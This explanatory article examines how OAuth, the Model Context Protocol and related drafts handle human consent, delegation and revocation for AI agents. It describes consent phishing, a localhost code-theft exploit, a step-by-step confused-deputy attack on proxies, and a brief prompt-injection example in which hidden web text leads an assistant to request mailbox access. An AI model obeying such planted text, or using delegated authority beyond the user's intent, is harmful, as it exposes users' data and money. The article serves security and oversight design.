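# What AI agent identity and delegation standards assume about human oversight

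## How software gets permission to act for a person

An AI agent is software that repeatedly consults a language model and calls tools or services to carry out a task. People often want agents to work with things that belong to them, such as a calendar, a mailbox or a bank account. The services that hold those things need a way to tell whether an agent is allowed to use them. Technical standards define how an agent proves what it is, how it shows that its principal (the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts) authorised it, and how that authority ends.

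OAuth 2.0, the most important of these standards, predates AI agents. It was published in 2012, when the software asking for access was usually a website or a phone app that did the same few things every time. Newer work builds on OAuth or exists alongside it. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common way for AI applications to connect to tools and data. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes OAuth, is working on several proposals for agent identity. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) has standards for verifiable credentials, which are signed statements about someone that a third party can check. All of these give humans some role, but how large a role varies considerably.

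Suppose Ana asks an AI assistant to arrange a work trip. The assistant reads her calendar through an MCP server, a program that offers the calendar to AI applications as a tool. It passes the hotel search to another company's agent, which finds a room and pays for it. Ana typed only one sentence, but at each step a service had to accept or refuse a request made in her name.

### Passwords and keys

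The quickest way to make this work is for Ana to give the assistant her password. Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, listed the problems with this. The application has to store the password, typically in clear text, and can reach everything the password opens for as long as the password lasts. Ana can't shut out one application without changing the password, which shuts out all the others too. A break-in at any of them exposes the password and everything it protects. Hardt's example was a printing service that needed some photos. An agent with Ana's password has the same access as the printing service would, but it also chooses its own next step.

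The practice has come back with agents. Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write in *Back to the Future* that handing agents personal and work credentials has quickly become common. Their blog post draws on public comments about a February 2026 concept paper. They object mainly on grounds of accountability, because a service can hold someone to a transaction only if it has checked who made it and what permission they had. When the assistant logs in as Ana, the service's records show Ana. If the booking has the wrong dates, nobody can tell from those records whether Ana or the software picked them. Fisher and Galluzzo call these "accountability gaps" and single out payments and health information, where it matters that nobody can later deny having made a transaction.

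What the assistant does here is usually called impersonation, because the service can identify only Ana and can't detect that an agent acted. Under the alternative, delegation, the agent has authority to act for Ana, and both remain identifiable.

The developer's equivalent of a shared password is the API key, a long string that a service accepts from whoever presents it. NIST describes long-lived keys as often the fastest way to get a prototype running. They also tend to open the whole service instead of one part of it, and people leave them in configuration files and logs. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) calls static keys an "antipattern" for agent identity, partly because a key carries no information about who is using it and partly because replacing one is awkward. The document, whose six authors work at companies including OpenAI,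 AWS and Okta, sets out a model called the Agent Identity Management System, or AIMS. An agent that Ana installs on her laptop may not need a password or key from her at all, because it can run under her own login with access to whatever she can reach.

*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), an April survey that drew on about 80 standards, papers and industry reports, says that 21.9% of organisations give agents their own identity. The rest run them on shared API keys (45.6%) or on credentials borrowed from people. These figures are second-hand and best read as approximate, but they fit what NIST heard from industry. Fisher and Galluzzo also report broad recognition that consumers will keep sharing passwords until the secure option is also the easy one.

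### The authorization code grant

OAuth replaces the password with an access token, a digital credential that a service accepts as proof of limited permission. Hardt defines four roles. The resource owner is whoever can grant access, here Ana. The client is the application that requests access, here the assistant. The resource server holds the protected data and accepts tokens; the MCP server in front of Ana's calendar fills this role. The authorization server checks who is making the request, obtains approval where required, and issues the tokens. The resource owner need not be a person, which matters for a work calendar because Ana's employer may have more say over it than she does.

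A client can get a token in several ways, which OAuth calls grants. The authorization code grant is the one built around a person, and Kasselman and colleagues call it the appropriate mechanism when a user delegates authority to an agent. For Ana's calendar, it works as follows.

| Step | What the software does | What Ana does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Request | The assistant sends Ana's browser to the authorization server, along with the assistant's identifier, the permissions it wants and a return address | Nothing new; she has already asked for the trip |
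| Sign-in | The authorization server establishes that this is Ana | Signs in, unless she already has a session open |
| Consent screen | The authorization server shows which application is asking, and for what | Approves or refuses |
| Code | The authorization server sends the browser back to the assistant with a short-lived code | Nothing |
| Token | The assistant trades the code for an access token, proving its own identity if it can | Nothing |
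| Call | The assistant presents the token to the MCP server and reads the calendar | Nothing |

The browser carries a code instead of the token because anything that passes through a browser can leak, for instance through its history. The code works only once, and Hardt recommends that it expire within ten minutes. The token goes straight from the authorization server to the assistant, which never sees Ana's password. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), a planned successor to the 2012 text, adds a further check. The assistant creates a secret at the start and sends only a scrambled version of it with the request. It must then produce the original to redeem the code, so a thief who has only the code cannot use it.

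The permissions in the request are called scopes, which are short labels that each name a kind of access, such as reading a calendar. Ana sees them on the consent screen and either approves or refuses the request there. We call that decision the consent event.

So Ana acts twice, probably within the same minute, and both times before the assistant has read any of her appointments. Earlier, the assistant's developer registered it with the authorization server, typically by filling in a web form. After the consent screen, the flow needs no human. The access token in Hardt's sample exchange lasts an hour, but the server may also issue a refresh token, which the client can trade for new access tokens without asking Ana. Hardt and colleagues leave the lifetime of refresh tokens to whoever runs the server. One policy they mention keeps a refresh token valid as long as the client uses it at least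 once every seven days. Under that policy, an assistant that checks Ana's calendar every morning might never have to ask her again.

Even two acts are more than the text strictly requires. The authorization server must verify who the resource owner is, but it can do that with a cookie from an earlier login. Hardt allows the server to get approval by asking the resource owner "or by establishing approval via other means", and the 2026 draft keeps those words. In a company, the other means could be an administrator who approved the assistant for the entire staff. Ana's browser would then go through the steps without her clicking anything. But Hardt also requires the server to ensure that a malicious client cannot get authorization without the owner's awareness and explicit consent, which helps only if the server can tell which clients are malicious.

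OAuth also has a grant that involves no user, called the client credentials grant. Software uses it to obtain a token on its own behalf or under an earlier arrangement. The hotel company's agent might well hold tokens of this kind.

### What the flow takes for granted

The consent screen works as oversight only if several things are true of the person looking at it. First, she has to be present, because the flow redirects a browser, which is of little use if nobody is at the browser.

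Otsuka and colleagues argue that OAuth 2.0 assumes a person consents in real time and that delegation involves a single hop, from one client to one resource server. Agents often act long after any human interaction, and they chain calls across several services in one task. Developers who apply OAuth to agents unmodified therefore resort to replaying the user's own token or using static keys with broad access, and either choice destroys the accountability that made OAuth useful.

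The point about timing is weaker than the point about the single hop, which is harder to get around. Refresh tokens already let a client work while the resource owner sleeps, so a gap between consent and action is nothing new. But the code grant gives the assistant no way to ask Ana for new consent if it discovers at three in the morning that it needs her expense account too. Later extensions partly solve this problem.

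Ana approved the assistant but not the hotel company's agent, which appeared nowhere on the screen and which the assistant may not have chosen yet when she clicked. The assistant must not pass its access token to that agent, because Hardt allows a client to share a token only with the authorization server and the resource servers that the token is for. But Hardt also acknowledges that the 2012 specification gives a resource server no way to check that the client presenting a token is the client that received it. A service that relied on the basic framework alone would therefore accept the token from the hotel company's agent. A later extension, token exchange, allows an authorization server to issue a new token that identifies both the user and the agent acting for her. Even so, Otsuka and colleagues found no production-ready standard that lets every service along the route trace authority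 across several agents back to the original person and verify it.

Ana also has to understand what she is approving. Hardt says the server should show her the client, the scope and the duration, and leaves it "up to the resource owner" to review them. In IETF documents, MUST marks a requirement and SHOULD marks a rule that an implementer may skip for a good reason. Most of the rules about what Ana sees are SHOULDs. In the 2026 draft, Hardt and colleagues leave most of the interaction between user and authorization server unspecified, but they recommend that the screen show the client's name, the developer or organisation that registered it, and the specific scopes.

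OAuth defines no scopes, so each authorization server defines its own. A scope for reading Ana's calendar covers her medical appointments and job interviews as well as her travel dates.

A well-made consent screen can still mislead the person reading it. Hardt and colleagues describe an attack called consent phishing, in which an attacker registers their own client with the real authorization server and sends the victim a link that requests access to her data. The link leads to the real server, where the victim signs in normally, perhaps with a passkey that no fake site could have captured, and sees a genuine consent screen. If she approves, the attacker gets access. Stronger sign-in doesn't prevent this, because the victim signs in herself and the attacker needs only her approval.

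Most of the remedies are up to the server's operator, who can restrict which scopes a client may request and check who its developer is. Those checks are harder when a client has not registered in advance, which may well happen when an agent uses a new service. The server should then take "additional measures" to verify that the user understands which client she is authorising, but the draft does not specify any. Authenticating a client that registered itself automatically shows only that it is the same client as before and does not prove its identity.

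In 2012, Hardt worried that people would get used to being redirected to pages that ask for a password. NIST now worries about "consent fatigue", a similar problem with requests for approval.

The last assumption is that Ana can withdraw permission she has given. OAuth improves on sharing a password because a server can cut off one application without affecting the others. The 2026 draft recommends that servers let resource owners see which clients have access and revoke their grants. This protects Ana only if she remembers that she approved the assistant, finds the right settings page, and recognises the name listed there. Revoking access to her calendar also doesn't undo what an agent has already done, such as paying for a hotel room.

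In their survey, Otsuka and colleagues argue that these weaknesses call for agent identity to be designed from first principles. Fisher and Galluzzo of NIST think that existing authorization patterns can accommodate many uses of agents, and that the bigger danger is people ignoring the standards they already have. The two positions are closer than they sound, since the survey rates OAuth 2.0 "partial", while SAML, an older sign-on standard, fails. NIST's position is stronger for the calendar, because the code grant suits that task and the practical alternative is giving the agent Ana's password, but the survey's position is stronger for the hotel payment.

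### Standards, drafts and proposals

Documents in this field look alike but carry very different weight. An RFC ("Request for Comments") is a document in the IETF's permanent published series, and only some RFCs are standards. Hardt's is on the standards track, so it went through public review and represents the consensus of the IETF community. A small ad hoc group wrote its predecessor, OAuth 1.0, which came out as an informational RFC. The W3C's nearest equivalent to a standards-track RFC is the Recommendation, a specification that the consortium has endorsed after review by its members and the public and after evidence that working implementations exist.

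Internet-Drafts rank below these. Anyone can write one, and it lapses after six months unless someone renews it. The IETF warns that drafts have "no formal status" and that the opinions in them belong to their authors alone. A draft gains some standing when a working group adopts it, which means the group has agreed to work on the document, not that anyone has approved its contents. According to the IETF's *Handling and Adoption of I-Ds by WGs* (2020), itself a draft, formal control of the text then passes from the original authors to the group. The text still needs rough consensus, first in the group and then across the IETF, before it can become an RFC.

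OAuth 2.1 is a working-group draft. Revision 16 appeared in September 2026, and the group aims to submit it for approval in December. Until the IETF approves it, the 2012 RFC remains the standard, although MCP already builds on the newer text. In April, the AIMS document was still an individual draft by Kasselman and colleagues that no working group had adopted. By September, the IETF's working group on workload identity, WIMSE, had adopted it, and a group draft had replaced the individual one.

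Other proposals already build on AIMS. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) adapts it for platforms that host many agents for each customer. That paper is a draft by a single author, at Anthropic, and AIMS is itself unfinished. In a draft, the word MUST marks a proposed rule, and even in an RFC it constrains only those who choose to conform.

### Three questions for any mechanism

In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue that every consequential action by an agent should be traceable to a human, stay within what that human delegated, and remain open to challenge afterwards. They found few documented deployments that reliably do all three from end to end. They also want the person to be able to step in while the task is running. Assessing any mechanism against these requirements means asking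 who consented to what, who can stop the agent, and who is responsible for its actions.

The code grant works reasonably well for the calendar. Ana agreed to let the assistant read it, and either she or the calendar provider can revoke that access. The provider issued the token to a particular client, so there is a company to go to when something goes wrong.

For the hotel payment, by contrast, Ana consented only to a trip, in a sentence she typed to the assistant that no authorization server processed. She can revoke the assistant's access to her calendar, but the other company's agent keeps whatever authority to pay it already has. If the room is wrong, the hotel's records could name Ana, the assistant or the search company, depending on whose credential the agent used.

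## Consent in the Model Context Protocol

Ana's assistant reaches her calendar through an MCP server, so MCP's rules apply on top of OAuth's. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* specification (revision 2026-07-28) builds on the OAuth 2.1 draft. It covers how an assistant that has never dealt with a particular server finds out where to ask for permission and how it identifies itself there. Older software settled these details in advance. Nearly all of the authorization flow runs between programs, and Ana takes part only once, near the middle.

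### From refusal to access token

The assistant first requests Ana's appointments from the calendar server without a token. The server rejects the request with the status code 401, "Unauthorized". Its reply can include the address of a file that describes the server, and it SHOULD also list the scopes that the assistant needs. The list matters because an assistant built to work with any server cannot determine in advance which of the calendar's permissions it needs. If the list is missing, the assistant SHOULD request every scope in the file. Those scopes are intended to "represent the minimal set" for basic use, but the specification does not require the server's operator to limit the file to that set.

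The file also lists at least one authorization server. If it lists several, the assistant chooses one under the rules in the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Server Discovery* (2026). Ana has no part in that choice, although it determines who will ask for her consent. The assistant then downloads a second file with the authorization server's identifier and the addresses for signing in and getting tokens. It MUST reject this file if the identifier differs from the one it expected, so that an attacker can't use a legitimate server's identifier in their own file.

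Next, the authorization server needs to identify the application making the request. Registering each application through a web form works when a developer deals with a few known services, but an assistant may connect to a new server every day. An IETF draft (2026) covers applications and servers with no earlier relationship, and MCP has adopted its method, the Client ID Metadata Document. The assistant's developer publishes a short file at a web address, and that address becomes the assistant's identifier. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026), the file must contain this address, the assistant's name, and the return addresses to which the authorization server may send Ana's browser. The authorization server SHOULD fetch the file, and it MUST check that the identifier in the file matches the file's web address and that the file lists the return address given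 in the request.

Anyone can write a reassuring name in such a file, but only someone who controls the domain can publish the file there. The Model Context Protocol proposal that introduced the method therefore bases trust on the client's domain. An authorization server can accept clients from any domain or only from approved ones.

If the assistant already has registration details for the server, it SHOULD use those first. If it can use neither those details nor a metadata document, it can fall back on Dynamic Client Registration, an older method in which the client registers itself automatically, though MCP's maintainers have deprecated it. The last resort is to prompt Ana for the details, which assumes that she can register an OAuth client herself and copy the result into a form.

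Metadata documents have a known weakness with assistants that run on the user's own computer, where the return address is usually "localhost", meaning the same machine. The November 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2025) page described how an attacker could exploit this. A malicious program on Ana's computer gives the real assistant's web address as its identifier and waits on localhost for the authorization code. Ana sees the real assistant's name and approves, and the malicious program collects the code. The page says authorization servers MUST "clearly display the redirect URI hostname", one of its few binding rules about what a consent screen shows. This helps very little here, because the real assistant's hostname is also "localhost". A warning about clients that return only to localhost would help more, but the page only recommends it, as a SHOULD.

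The assistant opens Ana's browser with a request that carries the scrambled secret OAuth 2.1 uses for Proof Key for Code Exchange (PKCE). MCP clients MUST use PKCE, and they MUST stop if the authorization server doesn't advertise support for it. Ana signs in, reads the consent page and approves. The specification's diagram of the complete flow shows these steps only as "User authorizes". The authorization server should include its identifier with the code it returns. The assistant compares any identifier it receives with the one it recorded earlier, so that an attacker who runs one authorization server cannot obtain codes issued by another.

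The assistant trades the code for a token. It MUST include the calendar server's address in a field called `resource`, both in this request and in the earlier one that opened the browser. An authorization server that supports the field issues a token for that address only, called the token's "audience". The assistant attaches the token to every request, and the calendar server MUST check that the token is meant for it before returning anything.

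A calendar token therefore does not work at the hotel's server. But the audience limits only where a token works, not who may present it. The limit also holds only if the server checks the audience. WorkOS (2026), a company that sells sign-in software, listed both the `resource` field and the server's audience check as "still widely omitted" in September, more than a year after they became mandatory.

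Suppose Ana approved only reading her calendar, and the assistant later needs to add the trip to it. The server SHOULD answer with the code 403 and the scopes that the operation needs, and the assistant SHOULD then go back to the authorization server for a token that includes them. MCP's term for this is step-up authorization. It lets Ana decide about writing to her calendar when the assistant has a reason to write, which is better than asking for everything at the start, but she still has to be at a browser to approve it. The new request also includes all the scopes that the assistant requested before. This preserves existing permissions, but permissions accumulate, and the flow has no step for giving up the ones the assistant no longer uses.

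### What the specification leaves out

Authorization is "OPTIONAL" for MCP implementations, so an operator may run a server that answers anyone, which is reasonable for a weather forecast. HTTP implementations that support authorization SHOULD conform to the specification. Few calendar providers would leave their servers open, so for private data the exception for local servers matters more than the option to omit authorization.

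In a local connection, the assistant starts the MCP server as a program on Ana's computer, and the two exchange text through standard input and output, or stdio. Implementations that use stdio "SHOULD NOT follow this specification, and instead retrieve credentials from the environment". The environment is often a setting that holds an API key. Ana, or whoever set up her laptop, creates the key on the calendar provider's website and pastes it into a configuration file, and no consent screen names the assistant. The exception is practical because a local program already runs under Ana's login, but it means that a large class of MCP connections has no consent event in OAuth's sense.

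MCP's maintainers have replaced it with a different consent event. *Auth0's Model Context Protocol Nov 2025 Specification Update (2026)* lists a request for explicit user consent before a client installs or runs a local server. That protects Ana from malicious programs, but it doesn't cover whether the assistant may read her calendar. Someone who understands the calendar question may have no idea whether to approve a local server.

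MCP's largest omission is the consent screen. The authorization server is responsible for "interacting with the user (if necessary)", and its implementation details are "beyond the scope of this specification". Apart from the hostname rule, MCP adds almost nothing to OAuth's recommendations for the screen. Whoever runs the authorization server decides how to describe each scope, whether Ana can grant one and refuse another, and whether to show her a screen at all. The operator also decides how long her approval lasts, as in OAuth generally.

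Because MCP does not specify the design of consent screens, two calendar servers can both conform to it while one explains exactly what the assistant will see and the other displays a code name for a scope next to a button. There is a case for leaving screen design out of the protocol, since any rules would have to suit banks, hospitals and hobby projects, and existing authorization servers already have their own screens.

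MCP also applies authorization "at the transport level", where it controls which messages get through. If one scope covers all changes to the calendar, a token with that scope lets the assistant add a dinner or delete every meeting in March. Other features, such as tool approval and elicitation, are for asking Ana about individual steps. Her consent also covers only the assistant and the server she approved. In *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, Tabata (2026) describes typical deployments as involving more than one client and crossing organisational boundaries, and the question of consent arises again with each new connection.

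### What changed between March 2025 and July 2026

MCP's authorization rules went through four revisions in sixteen months. Most of the changes protect tokens and codes from attackers. Fewer affect what Ana can decide, and some of those let her decide more while others let her decide less.

| Revision | Main security changes | Changes to the user's control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2025-03-26 | OAuth 2.1 with PKCE for all clients | A person signs in and approves access in a browser |
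| 2025-06-18 | Tokens tied to one server; servers may not pass them on | Some intermediary servers must ask the user about each new client |
| 2025-11-25 | Client ID Metadata Documents; clients must confirm PKCE support | Step-up requests; consent before running local servers; a route for employers to approve access |
| 2026-07-28 | Check on who issued the code; client credentials tied to one authorization server | No new consent requirement |

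The March revision of the Model Context Protocol (2025) was the first to use OAuth. In its worked example, the MCP server was also the authorization server, although the text allowed the two to be separate. A small developer who followed the example would have run Ana's sign-in and consent pages as well as a calendar tool. The June revision defined the MCP server as a resource server only and required it to point to an authorization server, which may belong to someone else. The change was mainly about security and architecture, but it also made it easier for Ana to get her consent screen from a company she already has an account with.

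The November revision made the biggest changes for users. Its list of changes (Model Context Protocol, 2025) includes the metadata documents that supply the name on the consent page and "incremental scope consent", the basis of step-up authorization, which gives Ana a second chance to decide. According to Auth0, the same revision also moved some authorization from the individual to the organisation, through the mechanism that later became Enterprise-Managed Authorization. This gave Ana's employer a way to decide for her.

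*The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) calls the July 2026 revision "a decisive security-hardening pass". The Model Context Protocol's official *Key Changes* page (2026) supports this description. It lists three authorization items under minor changes and a fourth, Dynamic Client Registration, under deprecations. All four concern how clients and servers identify each other.

That list omits one deletion from the authorization page. The November text let an assistant request every available scope when the server gives no guidance. It explained that general-purpose clients don't know enough to choose, and that asking for everything lets the authorization server "and end-user" settle the right permissions at the consent stage. The July text keeps the rule but drops the explanation. That may be ordinary editing, since the rest of the page was reorganised too. But the explanation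 revealed that the rule assumes Ana knows more about the calendar's scopes than the assistant does and can use the consent screen to remove the ones she doesn't want. The rule still depends on both assumptions, though MCP doesn't require either to be true.

### Passing tokens on, and the confused deputy

Many MCP servers don't hold any data themselves. A startup might offer a server that acts as a proxy between assistants and a large calendar provider. The simplest design would be for the server to send the provider the token it received from Ana's assistant. MCP has banned this since June 2025: the server "MUST NOT pass through the token it received from the MCP client". It has to get a separate token from the provider.

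Without the ban, the provider could mistake the assistant's request for the proxy's, or assume that the proxy had already checked the token. A proxy that accepted tokens meant for other services and forwarded them would also make the `resource` field ineffective. Under the ban, Ana's access depends on two grants, one from her to the assistant and another that lets the proxy use the provider. Whether she had any part in the second grant depends on how the startup set it up. Token exchange can preserve her identity across the two, but MCP's core rules don't require it.

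Even with separate tokens, a proxy can become a confused deputy, a program that someone tricks into using its authority on their behalf. The Model Context Protocol security guidance traces the problem to a combination of static client identifiers, dynamic registration and consent cookies.

1. The calendar provider knows the startup's proxy as a single client with one fixed identifier, however many assistants connect through it.
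2. Ana connects her assistant. The provider asks for her consent and leaves a cookie in her browser so that it won't have to ask again.
3. An attacker registers their own client with the proxy, which the proxy allows automatically, and sends Ana a link.
4. She clicks. Her browser goes through the proxy to the provider, which recognises the proxy's identifier and the cookie, and skips the consent screen.
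5. The provider sends a code to the proxy. The proxy issues a code of its own and sends it to the attacker's return address.
6. The attacker trades that code for a token and, as the Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* page describes the outcome, has access to the provider's service as the compromised user.

Ana approved the proxy for one assistant, and the provider applied her approval to another assistant that it couldn't detect. The attack involves no stolen password or forged consent screen.

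The remedy is additional consent: a proxy with a fixed identifier MUST get the user's consent for each dynamically registered client before it sends her on to the provider. Under the June 2025 edition of the Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* (2025), the proxy must also keep a list of the clients each user has approved, and its consent page MUST name the client and show which of the provider's scopes it is requesting. These requirements are stricter than MCP's rules for ordinary consent screens, where OAuth only recommends showing the client's name and scopes. Ana may see two screens in a row, one from the proxy and one from the provider. The core rule mentions only dynamically registered clients, and MCP's maintainers have since deprecated that kind of registration. The separate guidance requires consent for each client, which is the safer reading.

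Proxies are common partly because of the registration problem. AuthZed's *MCP and OAuth 2.1* cites an Obsidian Security figure that only 4% of authorization servers support dynamic registration, and argues that this pushes developers towards proxy workarounds. Both companies are security vendors, and AuthZed reports the figure second-hand. Metadata documents should eventually reduce the need for these workarounds, but only where authorization servers support them.

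### When the employer approves

Ana's employer may not want her to decide alone which assistants can read her work calendar. Enterprise-Managed Authorization, an optional extension that MCP's maintainers declared stable on 18 June 2026, lets the employer decide. InfoQ (2026) described the aim as replacing consent prompts for each server with a "zero-touch flow". According to the Model Context Protocol announcement, the user "is never redirected through a per-server consent screen".

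The decision moves to the company's identity provider, the service employees use to sign in to all their work software. An administrator first approves the calendar server for certain groups of staff. When Ana signs in to her assistant with her work account, the identity provider gives the assistant a signed statement of who she is. The assistant returns this statement to request access to the calendar server. The provider checks the company's policy, which can depend on Ana's group, her role or other conditions. If the policy allows access, the provider issues a second signed statement, called an Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant, or ID-JAG. (A JWT, or JSON Web Token, is a common format for signed statements.) The assistant presents the ID-JAG to the calendar's authorization server, which verifies the signature and returns an ordinary access token.

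The Model Context Protocol's *Identity assertion* documentation describes the ID-JAG as a statement that "this user, through this client, may reach this MCP server". The format comes from the IETF's OAuth working group, not from MCP. *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) defines it as a way to give an application access on a user's behalf "without a direct user-approval step at the authorization server". The required fields identify the user, the application, the identity provider that signed the statement and the authorization server that should receive it, and give the statement's issue and expiry times. In the document's example, the statement lasts 1,000 seconds (about 17 minutes). Optional fields record the scopes and when and how the user signed in. None of the defined fields records that the user agreed to anything.

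In the March draft by Parecki and colleagues, the user, here Ana, is what OAuth calls the resource owner. The authorization server doesn't need to get consent directly from her, because it has handed that authority to the identity provider. If her employer were the resource owner, an administrator's approval would be the owner's consent, and there would be nothing odd about leaving Ana out. The draft is about work accounts, and its abstract refers to "a common enterprise identity provider". The abstract of the 21 May version (IETF, 2026) refers more broadly to any identity provider that the receiving authorization server already trusts for single sign-on. That could also include services that people use to sign in to personal accounts, where no employer has a claim on the data.

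Anthropic's *Enterprise Managed Auth* documentation describes how this works in Claude, the company's assistant. When a server refuses a request that lacks a token, Claude normally shows a card asking the user to connect. With the extension, Claude instead fetches an assertion, gets a token and retries without showing the user anything. It also keeps a long-lived refresh token from the identity provider and uses it to get new assertions without involving the user.

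MCP's maintainers and the companies behind the Enterprise-Managed Authorization extension have good arguments for it. On the protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* page, they point out that individual approval makes new employees authorise dozens of services one by one, makes consistent policy impossible, and leaves security staff to revoke access service by service when someone leaves. They add that employees shouldn't need to understand the authorization details of every server their company uses. A post from the Agentic AI Foundation, by writers at solo.io and Okta, goes further and calls asking each user for consent "the wrong model" in a company. In Anthropic's *Centrally manage authorization for MCP connectors*, one customer reports connecting 2,000 employees with no extra steps. Administrators can also require that a work tool connect only through the company's identity provider,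 which prevents employees from linking a personal account to it by mistake.

The MCP page says revocation at the identity provider takes effect "immediately" across all clients, but Anthropic tells administrators that existing sessions last until the access token expires or someone revokes it. Anthropic's answer is to shorten token lifetimes, which is easy when renewal doesn't interrupt anyone. The published case for the extension comes mainly from companies that sell or use it, though that doesn't make the arguments wrong. Okta, the first supported identity provider and Parecki's employer, has a commercial interest in companies making these decisions in its product.

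MCP's maintainers call individual approval "ideal" for consumers because "it gives individuals control over what accesses their data". The case against having an administrator approve access for employees starts from the same concern, since Ana still has an interest in her data when she is at work. Her calendar may show a meeting with a union representative, for instance. Anthropic's customers can now connect services this way that include Slack, where colleagues message each other, and Granola, which takes notes in meetings. An administrator who approves these services for a whole department decides for everyone whose words they contain.

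One reply is that Ana's consent never gave her much protection. An employee who has to use the assistant will click "Approve", and someone who has already approved thirty screens probably won't read the next one. An administrator who reviews a server once, with time and some technical knowledge, may well protect her better than she would protect herself. That seems right for design files and bug reports, which belong to the company and reveal little about the people who work on them. It is less convincing for calendars and messages, because employees also learn from a consent screen that software is about to read them. The published flow has no step for telling employees what the administrator approved. A notice when the assistant first connects would solve much of that problem without bringing back the prompts.

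Companies can also make exceptions. Anthropic's settings let an administrator choose, for each role and each service, whether people connect individually or through the identity provider. Until June, an administrator had to enable a service in Claude, and then each user had to authorise it. A company that wanted its staff to agree separately to calendars and messages could keep that arrangement, but the administrator would make that choice.

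### How many servers use OAuth

MCP is widely used. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that the software kits developers use to build with MCP are downloaded more than 400 million times a month, four times as often as at the start of the year, and that Claude's directory lists over 950 servers. Download counts are a poor guide to how many people use MCP because automated systems download the same kit repeatedly. The counts also contain no information about authorization.

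People usually say that 8.5% of MCP servers use OAuth, a figure generally credited to the security company Astrix, which published an analysis of about 5,200 open-source servers in October 2025. A survey of public code counts a hobby project the same as a server with a million users, and it misses commercial servers with private code, which are the most likely to have a sign-in system. Many open-source servers also run locally over stdio, where the MCP specification advises against the OAuth flow. The percentage is therefore a weak measure of how many developers ignore the specification, and it predates Client ID Metadata Documents and the stable release of Enterprise-Managed Authorization. It is better evidence that, at least in late 2025, connecting an assistant to an open-source MCP server rarely involved an OAuth consent screen.

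## Turning a request in plain language into permissions

Ana typed "arrange my trip, keep it under 900 euros", which an OAuth scope can't express. A token might carry one scope for reading her calendar and another for making bookings, but neither can specify a price, a city or a date, so the token would permit a €4,000 suite as well as a €120 room. Surapani and colleagues give the example of `email.send`, a scope that doesn't specify who may receive the email or what it may contain.

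Ana's sentence also omits the dates, and it doesn't specify whether the 900 euros include meals or whether she would mind a room that she can't cancel. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) provides useful terms for this. Expressed intent is the request as the user stated it, and inferred intent is the software's interpretation of it. Authorized intent is the part of that interpretation that the applicable scopes and policies allow. All three terms refer to the content of requests, because no server can observe what Ana had in mind.

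### A structured request for the hotel

Rich Authorization Requests (RAR), which the IETF published as RFC 9396 in 2023, let a client ask for something more specific than a scope. The client sends one or more structured objects in a field called `authorization_details`. Suppose the assistant has found a train for €310 and decides to keep €50 in reserve, which leaves €540 for the hotel. Its request might look like this:

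```json
"authorization_details": [
  {
    "type": "hotel_booking",
    "locations": ["https://api.hotel.example"],
    "actions": ["reserve", "pay"],
    "city": "Lisbon",
    "check_in": "2027-02-09",
    "check_out": "2027-02-12",
    "max_total": { "currency": "EUR", "amount": "540.00" }
  }
]
```

The authorization server can show these details to Ana and attach the approved version to the token. The hotel's service can then refuse a charge of €600, which it could not do with only a booking scope.

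RFC 9396 requires only the `type` field and defines a few common ones, such as `locations` and `actions`. Whoever runs the service defines the rest. The `hotel_booking` type above is invented, and another hotel company might call it `room_reservation` and cap the price per night instead of the total. Surapani and colleagues, whose review covers standards as of mid-August 2026, conclude that RAR needs a shared vocabulary and "a translation from natural-language tasks that no standard supplies". Hotels could probably agree on a vocabulary if they had a commercial reason to, but the translation is harder because it involves deciding what Ana meant.

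The object above already contains several such decisions. Ana never mentioned €540, and any wish she has to stay near her meeting is missing from the object. A worked example in the review by Surapani and colleagues has a similar gap, apparently by accident. A user asks an agent to book the cheapest flight to Tokyo next Tuesday. The agent finds one for $847, and its permission allows up to $1,500. The user named no figure, and the example gives no source for the $1,500. The agent could buy a $1,400 ticket within its authority, although the user asked for the cheapest.

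### The mission, and who translates it

In the AIMS draft, Kasselman and colleagues call what Ana typed the agent's mission, meaning the task or objective the agent will pursue. An agent may receive its mission from a user, a system or another agent, and they note that people usually express missions in natural language. They expect a planning step to turn the mission into a list of required permissions before the agent requests any, but they treat how this happens as "out of scope".

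That is a reasonable boundary for a document that mainly explains how to combine existing standards. But the rest of the authorization process depends on the planning step's result. The draft recommends that agents request only the minimum permissions a task needs, which leaves the agent to judge what those are. It also forbids giving the language model access to the agent's credentials. This stops the model from leaking them, but the model can still influence which permissions the agent requests.

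The assistant may write the request that Ana has to approve. With ordinary scopes, an application picks from a list of permissions written by the service's designers. In a structured request, the assistant also fills in the amounts, dates and actions, and Ana checks its interpretation of her sentence on a page that may not show the sentence. Surapani and colleagues call this a circularity, because the model that needs authorization also produces the policy that governs it. Someone who manipulates the model's input could obtain extra authority through the approval process. For instance, hidden text on a hotel's web page might lead the assistant to request access to Ana's mailbox "to find the confirmation", which sounds plausible enough to approve.

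### McGuinness on mission shaping

Karl McGuinness's *The Mission Shaping Problem* gives the fullest account of why it is difficult to turn a plain-language request into permissions. He uses "mission shaping" to mean turning such a request into limits that software can enforce. In his example, a chief financial officer asks an agent to assemble the papers for a board meeting, reconcile the final numbers, and come back for approval before releasing anything. The request becomes a proposal, a person approves the proposal, and a system converts it into detailed permissions, with meaning liable to be lost at every step.

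Assembling the papers might include contacting the legal team, or it might only mean gathering files. Software can resolve this ambiguity only with a shared definition of which operations and data the task involves. McGuinness observes that no such definition exists, so every implementer invents one. The officer also can't check the result, because she approved a description in ordinary language and the system enforces rules written for machines. Those rules might also allow access to personnel records without her noticing.

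Many systems use a language model to translate requests into permissions, and the same request can produce different permissions on different runs, even when nobody is attacking the system. McGuinness concludes that where the stakes are high, a model should only propose permissions, with a separate review before they take effect. He also suggests generating the summary that the user reads from the final permissions instead of the original proposal, so that an over-broad permission has a chance of appearing in it.

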